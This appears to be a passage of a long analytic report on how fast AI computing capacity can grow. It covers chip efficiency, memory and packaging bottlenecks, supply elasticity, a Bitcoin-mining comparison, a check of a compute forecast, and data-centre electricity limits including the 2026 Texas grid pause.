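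TSMC's roadmap would help close this gap. The company expects the bandwidth of a high-end package to rise 34-fold between 2024 and 2029. The number of memory stacks only triples, from 8 to 24, so each stack must become about 11 times as fast. Better technology would therefore account for most of the gain in bandwidth, unlike the gain in transistors, which comes mostly from using more silicon.

AI agents need a lot of memory because an agent may work through hundreds of steps and reuse most of the earlier text at each one. SemiAnalysis explains that a data centre must keep the caches for that text, move the overflow to slower memory, and either send caches between chips or route each conversation to the chips that already hold its cache. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that different uses of agents need very different ratios of computing speed to memory, so a chip that suits one may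 be wasteful for another.

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* shows that a chip's specifications can be misleading. It compares two Nvidia systems running the same large model. The GB300 costs 1.2 times as much per hour as the GB200 and, based on its specifications, should run the model at most 1.5 times as fast, which would give at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. In the most favourable setting, the measured figure was 2.31 times. The GB300 has more memory, so engineers could divide the work among the chips in a way that did not fit on the GB200.

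In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported yearly growth of 4.6-fold in the world's agent capacity and 2.6-fold in its 8-bit compute. At those rates, each unit of compute could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. The capacity estimate uses Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Counts of H100-equivalents can thus understate how quickly the supply of AI labour grows. They may be a better guide to training, since a training run processes many tokens at once and reuses each parameter many times.

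A benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis found an even larger gain in energy efficiency. Forkast reports that one megawatt of GB300 systems ran about 20 times as many agents as one megawatt of H200s, the H100's successor with more memory, when each agent had to produce 20 tokens per second. The GB300 system connects 72 chips closely enough to share work. A system of eight AMD chips ran 4 percent as many agents per megawatt as the GB300 system, but Artificial Analysis set it up without AMD's help, and better software might improve the result. The 20-fold gain on this one task also can't be used to predict how the same chips would perform on others.

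### Did lower costs reach buyers in 2026?

Better chips make computing cheaper for a developer only if sellers pass on the savings. They have little reason to do so when buyers are competing for every chip, as they were in 2026.

Rental prices are the clearest sign that scarcity outweighed better technology. Rents for older GPUs rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, even though they should fall as more efficient chips arrive. A developer paying the new price therefore got 23 percent less computing time per dollar on the same chip. Developers with long fixed-price contracts avoided the increase.

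The evidence on purchases is less clear, because Epoch AI's series on price-performance ends with 2025. Until then, buyers of new chips benefited, since a GB300 gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H100's own price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It would have had to fall to about $11,000 to match the GB300's performance per dollar, but by then Nvidia was selling few H100s. Memory may have pushed up the cost of newer chips in 2026. A headline finding from May 2026 on Epoch AI's page *Our latest work* was that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

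Companies that design their own chips keep more of the savings. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave Google 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300. This was partly because Google paid its manufacturing partners a modest margin over their costs, while GB300 buyers paid Nvidia a much larger one. Customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's margin, so Google may keep most of this advantage.

A chip shortage can raise the price of renting chips without making AI more expensive for its users, because better software can more than offset the increase by reducing the computing needed for each answer.

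### How much room is left?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chip technology could improve about another 100-fold before it reaches its limits. Computing per watt has recently grown 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold improvement would take 14 to 18 years. Progress may slow well before then as each gain becomes harder to achieve.

Chen and colleagues set researchers a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year. If chips have only a 100-fold gain left, at least a tenfold gain would have to come from new kinds of hardware or from better AI models and software, and the paper calls for both.

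New kinds of hardware could eventually go much further, but physics sets a limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

*T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so each FLOP takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 250 million times the minimum for one bit.

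A chip can't get 250 million times as efficient, though, because a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, efficiency can improve by at most a factor of about a million. Davidson and colleagues also estimate a total possible improvement of about a factor of a million if chips approach Landauer's limit. At recent rates, that would take 40 to 50 years.

Landauer's limit applies only to computations that erase information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy per operation than the limit. But nobody has built one that could compete with an AI chip.

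## How quickly does a surge in demand become installed capacity?

Bostrom expected a surge in demand to raise hardware prices before it raised supply, so his third route to more hardware depends on how long that delay lasts. Economists measure producers' response by the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 percent. An elasticity of 3 means that a 1 percent price rise brings 3 percent more chips, while zero means that output stays the same however high the price goes.

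### Weeks, months and years

No extra chips can arrive in the first weeks after demand surges. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and package them about 8 weeks before. An extra order placed at the start of January therefore yields no chips before late April, even if a factory starts on it at once. Until then, a higher price can only move existing chips from one user to another, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

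Within months, companies that design AI chips can outbid other customers for the output of existing factories. TSMC makes phone processors and AI chips with closely related processes, so it can switch some production from one to the other.

Manufacturers can open new packaging and memory lines in one to two years. They have to order and install the machines, then adjust them until few enough products are faulty. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports, for example, that the chip maker GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make silicon interposers for TSMC. These are the bases that carry data between the dies and the memory in a CoWoS package. GlobalFoundries expects to increase production in the first half of 2028.

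New chip factories take several years to reach volume production. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A factory in Japan went much more smoothly but still took more than two and a half years from the start of construction in April 2022.

Supply elasticity grows along this sequence because producers can change more things the longer they have. Suppose buyers quadruple their spending on chips, and output is proportional to the price raised to the power ε, the elasticity. Price times output must equal spending, so

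$$\text{price rises by a factor of } 4^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}, \qquad \text{output by a factor of } 4^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

The elasticities in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Time to respond | What producers can change | Elasticity | Price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Nothing | 0 | 4× | 1× |
| Months | Who gets the output of existing factories | 0.5 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
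| One to two years | Packaging and memory lines | 1 | 2× | 2× |
| Several years | Chip factories | 3 | 1.4× | 2.8× |

In the first row the extra money buys no extra computing at all. It goes to whoever already owns the chips.

### The scarcest part sets the limit

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, but over 90 percent of its HBM and CoWoS packaging.

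Suppose these four companies could outbid every other customer overnight. They could then get at most 1/0.12, or 8.3 times, as many logic dies as before. But if they already used 90 percent of the HBM, they could get at most 1/0.9, or 1.11 times, as much memory. With the same amount of memory in each chip, the increase in finished chips is the smaller of the two:

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{0.12},\ \frac{1}{0.9}\right) = 1.11$$

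If AI chip designers outbid phone and computer makers until they had half of the world's advanced logic production, they would get about four times as many dies as before. They could still finish only 11 percent more AI chips, because they would not have enough memory for the remaining dies and would have to store them.

Designers could get more chips from the same supply of memory by putting less in each one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. If Nvidia went back to the smaller amount, the same supply would be enough for about twice as many chips, provided TSMC could package them. Each chip would do as much arithmetic as a B300 but could hold the working memory of far fewer users. Designers have instead been adding memory to each chip, which suggests they think the memory is worth more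 than the extra chips.

Memory makers can also switch some of their production from ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones and computers, to HBM, which is a stack of DRAM dies. This takes extra equipment for stacking and testing. HBM also needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit, so each gigabyte of HBM made this way means about three fewer gigabytes of DRAM for other electronics.

This has contributed to a sharp rise in the price of ordinary memory. In July 2026, Sims reported in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that memory makers had raised prices fivefold since the previous year. That figure is for memory in general, and the price of HBM may have risen less because chip designers usually buy it under contracts agreed well in advance.

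### How fast capacity grew after ChatGPT

Nvidia had begun selling the H100 a few months before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022, 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023, 151,000 in the second and 422,000 in the fourth. That is a 13-fold increase in a year, though part of it would have happened anyway as the H100 replaced older models.

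Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold per quarter across all AI chips had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the later rate, the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months.

Epoch AI had published a faster rate in January 2026, 3.3-fold a year or a doubling every seven months. It had fitted a single exponential trend to all quarters since the start of 2022, so the exceptional growth of 2023 raised the average for the whole period. This table shows the effect in Nvidia's sales, adding up the estimates for its different chips in the third quarter of each year.

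| Third quarter | Nvidia chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9× |

Nvidia's sales grew by an average factor of 3.2 a year over the three years, but more slowly in each of the last two. The October estimate is the better guide to the current pace because it separates 2023 from later years and includes newer data. In three years, additions would grow 36-fold at the old rate and 16-fold at the new one.

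Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July. Any slowdown may just reflect a gap in buying between chip generations.

The current pace is also less unusual than it sounds. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of the stock of Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That period includes the surge of 2023, so growth before the boom was probably slower.

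Supply becomes more elastic with time after a single jump in demand, but demand kept jumping, so growth did not speed up after 2023. At the first jump, factories had spare capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that AI chips used at most 3 percent of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and cites reports that the lines sometimes ran at only 70 percent of capacity. At the later jumps, packaging lines and then memory lines were full, so manufacturers had to build more of them before they could increase output.

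A single designer can still grow much faster than the industry. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, had doubled the computing power it shipped in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Since production takes about four months, Broadcom must have secured the dies, memory and packaging well before the quarter began.

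### From packaging to memory, and perhaps to logic

Packaging was the first serious bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025 the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC was already expanding fast. It could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is almost a fivefold increase in two years, and it is the best evidence that packaging can grow quickly when its maker is confident of demand. As it grew, the four designers' share fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent, according to Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026. (The figure of over 90 percent is for 2025 as a whole and comes from a separate estimate.)

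Memory then became the limiting component. Micron, one of three makers of HBM, put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that memory's share of the cost rose from 52 to 63 percent over that period. These figures imply that the designers' spending on HBM rose about 2.7-fold, from around $12 billion to around $32 billion, while the market roughly doubled.

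They managed this by taking over memory that others had been buying. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that about 38 percent of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go into the four designers' chips. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new American export controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December, worth about $1.4 billion. When the controls closed the Chinese market, that supply became available to American designers. Estimates for a single quarter are less reliable than annual ones, but this one fits the reports of stockpiling.

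Such a gain can happen only once. By the second half of 2025 the four companies were using nearly all the world's HBM, so they could then get more only if memory makers produced more. All three makers were effectively sold out in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Sims reports that SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, and Adata expect DRAM shortages to continue into the next decade. Both companies sell memory and have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices.

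Logic dies could be the next bottleneck. So far they have been less of a constraint, because AI chip designers could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. But AI's share of the market is growing. If the number of AI dies doubles every year while factory capacity grows by 15 percent a year, as Dean assumes, a share of 12 percent in 2025 would become 21 percent in 2026 and 36 percent in 2027. Nvidia's move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Rubin will also concentrate demand on the newest factories.

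Other chips for AI data centres need the same factories. *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, a June 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, summarized a report by analysts. They expected TSMC's supply to fall 15 to 20 percent short of demand in 2027, mainly because companies wanted more server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. Nvidia can easily outbid the makers of cheap phones, but outbidding the makers of server CPUs is much harder, and less useful because Nvidia's own customers need those CPUs.

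### Prices and plans in late 2026

By October 2026 there were several signs that the supply chain was under strain, but few came from the companies themselves. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm TrendForce, reported that TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent. Asianet Newsable, citing Taiwan's *China Times*, gave a range of 10 to 20 percent. Both reports ultimately rely on unnamed supply-chain sources, possibly the same ones, and TSMC had not confirmed the increase.

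Wafers may get more expensive too. In July, The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, a Reuters story based on reporting by Nikkei Asia, put the increase at 5 to 10 percent from the start of 2027. TSMC declined to comment on prices. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in June that he would like to raise them, but not as abruptly as some memory companies had. According to Sims, customers who order more than they had forecast may have to pay a further 10 to 15 percent.

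These increases would barely change the cost of an AI chip. Packaging makes up about 15 percent of the cost of its components and logic about 13 percent, so a 20 percent rise in the price of packaging and a 10 percent rise in the price of logic would together raise component costs by a little over 4 percent. A 20 percent rise in the price of memory would add almost 13 percent. Buyers also pay the designer's profit margin, so the chip's final price could rise by a smaller percentage than its component costs.

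Most phones and laptops don't use CoWoS packaging, so a higher price for it would hardly affect them directly. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* predicts a wider indirect effect, because phone and laptop makers have to compete with AI companies for memory and factory output.

The equipment shortage matters more for the speed of expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that some chipmaking machines now take as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts and ordered this year's machines at existing prices to get them on time. TSMC and its partners also need more testing machines for the same number of chips, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long.

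Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. Its expected chip output need not have risen as much. A company buys most of its equipment to add capacity, so a small change in its capacity target can cause a large change in its orders. If a factory with a capacity of 100 planned to add 50 and now needs to add 95, its equipment orders rise 1.9-fold, but its final capacity rises only from 150 to 195, or by 30 percent. Equipment makers then face a much larger surge in demand than chip makers do, which helps explain the longer waits.

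Estimates of how much CoWoS capacity TSMC will have also conflict.

| Report | 2026, wafers per month | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | |
| Asianet Newsable, citing *China Times* | Over 130,000 | Over 200,000 | |
| UDN, citing analysts in June | | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 at year-end |

The first source implies that capacity will more than double in 2027, and the second that it will grow by about half. Some of the figures may be yearly averages and others year-end levels, which would account for part of the difference. None is a published TSMC target. The figures imply that capacity will grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year over two years, from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. That is somewhat slower than in 2025.

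These reports also show why supply elasticity is hard to measure from prices. TSMC began expanding CoWoS capacity long before it considered raising the price, because customers had told it how much they wanted to buy. If capacity grows by 50 to 110 percent while the price rises by 10 to 20 percent, dividing one by the other gives an elasticity between 2.5 and 11, but that ratio doesn't show how supply responds to price. TSMC keeps prices fairly steady and makes customers wait, so the length of the queue is a better sign of scarcity than the price.

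### Why suppliers hold back

Memory makers have good reasons to hesitate before building new factories, even when their existing ones are sold out. Memory from different companies is largely interchangeable, and when all of them expand at once, prices collapse. After the pandemic boom in electronics, Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when it lost $5.8 billion. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division also lost money that year.

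A factory outlives most booms. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion, takes two years to build and runs for ten. In a boom it earns $8 billion a year after running costs, and in a glut $1 billion. If the boom continues for *b* years after the plant opens, the total earnings in billions of dollars are

$$8b + 1 \times (10 - b) = 10 + 7b$$

Even with no interest to pay, the owner needs *b* to be at least 1.4 years to recover the $20 billion. The boom must therefore last about three and a half years from the decision to build. If the boom ends as the plant opens, the owner loses $10 billion.

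Customers can take on some of this risk by paying in advance. If they contribute $5 billion towards the plant, which they forfeit by not buying the memory, the owner's worst loss falls to $5 billion, and the boom needs to last only about eight and a half months after the plant opens. Epoch AI mentions reports that major customers have offered SK Hynix something like this, including money for new production lines and for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Neither SK Hynix nor the customers appear to have confirmed the offers.

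Prepayments make suppliers more willing to build, but they don't speed up construction. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and sold 44 in 2024. If a customer of SK Hynix pays for one, SK Hynix may get it sooner, but another chip maker then has to wait longer. ASML can produce more machines only if it and its suppliers expand.

Suppliers also have a reason to build slowly even if they are sure that demand will last. Only three companies make HBM, so each is large enough to affect the price. If one makes 10 percent more and this pushes its price down by 10 percent, its revenue falls slightly while its costs rise. But a company that expands too slowly loses customers to the other two.

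Orders are a poor guide to what customers will need. When chips are scarce, buyers often order more than they want, hoping to receive enough, and cancel the surplus when supply improves. Hou said that TSMC had never seen demand rise so much or change so often. A careful manufacturer treats such orders as overstated, and deposits help it identify the serious ones. Suppliers also have reason to be cautious because investors doubt whether AI will earn back its costs, a concern that drove down AI-linked shares in autumn 2026.

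### Bitcoin mining, a faster surge

The boom in Bitcoin mining from 2013 shows how quickly hardware can grow when few of these limits apply. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running a simple calculation, called a hash, over and over until one of them finds a suitable result. The software adjusts the difficulty of the task so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. Anyone can therefore estimate the speed of all mining machines together:

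$$\text{hashes per second} \approx \frac{\text{difficulty} \times 2^{32}}{600}$$

| Start of year | Trillion hashes per second | Growth over a year | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21 | | $13 |
| 2014 | 10,000 | about 480× | $770 |
| 2015 | 290,000 | 29× | $315 |
| 2016 | 740,000 | 2.6× | $430 |

In 2013 the price of a bitcoin rose almost 60-fold, and total mining speed rose several hundredfold. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025.

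Much of the difference came from chips designed only for mining. Miners had been using graphics cards, and the first machines with the new chips were about 100 times as fast as a good card. Designers could have these simple chips made on older production lines with free capacity, and they needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

The spending was also tiny. At roughly $1,000 per trillion hashes per second, about the going price in mid-2014, all the capacity miners added that year cost around $300 million. The four big AI chip designers spent more than 170 times as much on components in 2025. The world's chip factories could meet a surge as small as the miners' with spare capacity, but AI demand is now large enough to fill whole product lines.

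The price of bitcoin fell by more than half in 2014, yet mining capacity grew 29-fold, largely because machines ordered during the boom were still arriving. Many miners had paid for them months in advance. Two young manufacturers of mining machines, HashFast and CoinTerra, were bankrupt by early 2015. Memory makers deciding whether to build for AI also risk demand falling before their new capacity is ready, but on a far larger scale and with plants that take years to finish.

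When miners later had to compete for advanced chips, capacity grew much more slowly. In 2021 the price of bitcoin reached a record of nearly $69,000, but a global chip shortage held back production, and total mining speed rose only about 1.3-fold. China also banned mining that year, which forced many owners to switch off or move their machines, so the shortage explains only part of the slowdown.

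### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He expected the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute 1.35-fold growth a year and increased chip production 1.65-fold. He expected packaging and memory to limit production.

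TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity about 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow at the same pace. Dean thought both companies would beat their plans and double their output every year, but he discounted some of that gain because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. The capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, rose almost 1.9-fold in 2025.

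The table compares his forecast with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The figures for later years assume that quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold so far | Running, if installation takes three months | Running, if it takes six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million | 42 million | 33 million |
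| 2027 | 100 million | 137 million | 108 million | 86 million |

The forecast has held up well. At the end of 2025, the world was slightly ahead of it or slightly behind it, depending on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. The estimates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90 percent intervals for individual chips typically span a factor of two, and the totals include retired chips.

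Two errors in Dean's forecast partly cancelled out. He put the world's stock at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 6.7 million. He also expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. If additions continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, still faster than he forecast.

He also expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, as its share of the world's total rose. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew faster than that if estimated from its power capacity, and slightly more slowly if estimated from its spending.

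Dean was right that packaging and memory would limit production before logic did. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, after which he expected growth in output to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. The shortfall that analysts now predict for 2027 would bring that limit forward. Dean's comparison of the number of AI chips with the capacity of TSMC's factories leaves out the server CPUs that the same data centres would need.

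## Can electricity supply and investment keep pace?

A finished AI chip needs a building, electricity and cooling before it can run. Companies must pay for the chip and everything it needs long before they earn the money back.

### One gigawatt in chips and dollars

AI chips use less than half of the power that a data centre needs. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems running at full load, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by three factors:

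- 1.53 for the rest of each server, such as its general-purpose processors and internal connections
- 1.14 for other computing equipment, such as the switches between servers
- 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses

The product is 2.44. A GB200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts, so its share of the whole site needs about 2,930.

Published figures for a data centre's power don't always make clear whether they include cooling. If one gigawatt powers only the computing equipment, it can run GB200s equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. If it must also cover cooling and losses, it can run about 340,000 GB200s, equivalent to 850,000 H100s.

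Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and Colossus 1 cost about $37 billion per gigawatt when it opened. The cost per gigawatt hardly changed in two years, although the newer chips do more computing with the same power.

Electricity costs much less than the equipment. With cooling, a gigawatt of computing equipment needs 1.4 GW of supply, or about 12 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that data centres paid 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to $1.1 billion a year. The $38 billion for the site, spread over six years, is $6.3 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only 14 percent.

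### How much electricity AI uses

Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI. Peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Actual use was lower, because chips seldom run at full load and some were not yet installed. If 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running, they would have needed roughly 24 GW at full load.

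AI still uses a small share of all electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts it at a few percent of American consumption, compared with 8 percent for lighting and 12 percent for air conditioning. But data centres' power demand has been doubling roughly every year. This is consistent with the figures for chips. If the stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year and computing per watt improves 1.3- to 1.4-fold, power demand grows 1.9- to 2-fold.

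Five more doublings would take 30 GW to 960 GW by the end of 2030, twice the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023. Nobody seems to expect that much. In August 2025 Epoch AI considered more than 100 GW worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. Ostrovsky's more recent figure is 100 GW for the United States alone. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the highest forecast here, up to 327 GW worldwide, from the research organisation RAND. Even that would mean growth of about 1.6-fold a year from 30 GW, so all three forecasts imply that the doubling will stop well before 2030.

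The forecasts also start from different estimates of current capacity. Epoch AI's August 2025 projection assumed that American AI data centres had about 5 GW, half the world's capacity, which implies about 10 GW worldwide. RAND expected about 21 GW for 2025. The estimate of 30 GW came a few months later. The estimates differ partly because capacity was growing quickly during the year, and partly because one may count chips sold and another data centres in operation.

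### Waiting for power

Most of the equipment that brings electricity to a data centre takes longer to obtain than the chips. The first five waiting times in this table are from Epoch AI's August 2024 study, and the last is from Ostrovsky.

| What a project needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years |
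| A power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
| A large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| A gas or solar plant | Under 2 years to build |
| xAI's first 140 megawatts in Memphis, with its own gas turbines | 122 days |

The build time for a gas plant covers only construction, and the wait for a turbine may be longer. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW. That is four years of production at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in mid-2026.

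Developers in a hurry therefore generate power on site with smaller turbines, as xAI did. This shortens the wait, but Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines. Gas is also the main reason the share of data centres' electricity from nonrenewable sources rose from about 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2026.

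Chips take only about four months to make, so a developer that orders them before looking for electricity may have to leave them in storage for a year or more. Large companies avoid this by reserving sites and power years ahead. If demand surges unexpectedly, developers can use only sites that already have power for the first year or so, and they have to displace whatever was going to run there.

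### The Texas pause

Governments can lengthen the wait for a grid connection at short notice, as Texas did in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres that had asked to connect to the state's main power grid. In response, ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more that same day, and suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of large users that wanted to connect.

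Interconnection requests in Texas had reached an estimated 474 GW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). The grid's record peak is a little over 90 GW. Developers had a reason to request far more than they would build, because losing a place in the queue would hurt them much more than the expense of applying. Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

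ERCOT sorted the requests in September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the result:

| Category | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier of Batch Zero | 204 | 66 GW |
| Second tier of Batch Zero | 158 | 128 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302 GW |

Projects in the top tier alone requested more than twice as much electricity as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw, though not every project is for AI. ERCOT also sent 461 data centres a survey of about 130 questions, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The questions covered their water use, financial assistance, ownership and ability to supply their own power.

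A company with its own generators could have avoided the pause on grid connections. But on 21 September Abbott ordered a second pause, this time on all permits that data centres needed from the state's environmental agency, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Gas turbines need such permits, so companies that didn't already have them could no longer use turbines to avoid the first pause.

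The agency began issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks later. As of 28 November, however, National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due by 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

BloombergNEF warned in August that Texas's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Much of that capacity might never have been built, so the actual loss could be much smaller. The audit may also help serious projects by removing speculative ones from the queue. But it blocked connections for almost four months in a state where many developers wanted to build, and they could not have paid for an exemption.

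### Is electricity the tightest limit?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, presents electricity as the main obstacle to American leadership in AI. Its argument is more about time and permission than cost. A company can fly chips to any country, but it can't move a substation, and a new transmission line needs the consent of many landowners and officials.

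That consent may become harder to get if voters blame data centres for their bills. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in early 2026, and that data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. The evidence is mixed, since retail prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

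Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes the opposite view, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Buyers of AI chips can pay for expensive electricity because the chips are worth much more. At $2 per H100-hour, a gigawatt of GB200s brings in about $21 billion a year in rent, so a year's delay costs far more than a year's electricity. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt. A plant large enough for that gigawatt and its cooling would cost $1.3 billion, and even at three times the price it would raise the cost of the site by only a tenth.

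Developers also have alternatives to one large grid connection. They can build solar panels with batteries, although today's batteries discharge within hours, or spread the work over many sites. They could also agree to use less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky notes that if data centres gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption at peak times, the American grid could serve another 76 GW. Few do this so far, because shutting down part of a data centre during a training run is technically difficult.

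In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that building and running new gas plants would add 20 percent to the cost of a developer's H100s, and that this would rise to 40 percent by 2030. It expected power to become a larger part of the cost because chips improve faster per dollar than per watt. If a dollar buys eight times as many FLOP per second and each needs a quarter of the power, every dollar spent on chips needs twice as much power. The two Colossus sites don't yet show this trend, since a gigawatt cost about the same at both.

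The chip market suggests that memory supply was a tighter limit than electricity in 2026. Memory makers sold out and limited the number of chips that companies could buy. If data centres had been unable to power more chips, unsold chips would have piled up and their makers would have had to cut prices. Electricity still delayed individual sites, and it may become the tighter limit once memory production catches up.

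### Forecasts for 2030, checked against 2026

In its August 2024 study Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, and about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow:

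| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many American sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips (20–400 million H100-equivalents) | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because some training steps must happen one after another, so a large enough run would take too long however many chips it used. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, followed by chip production.

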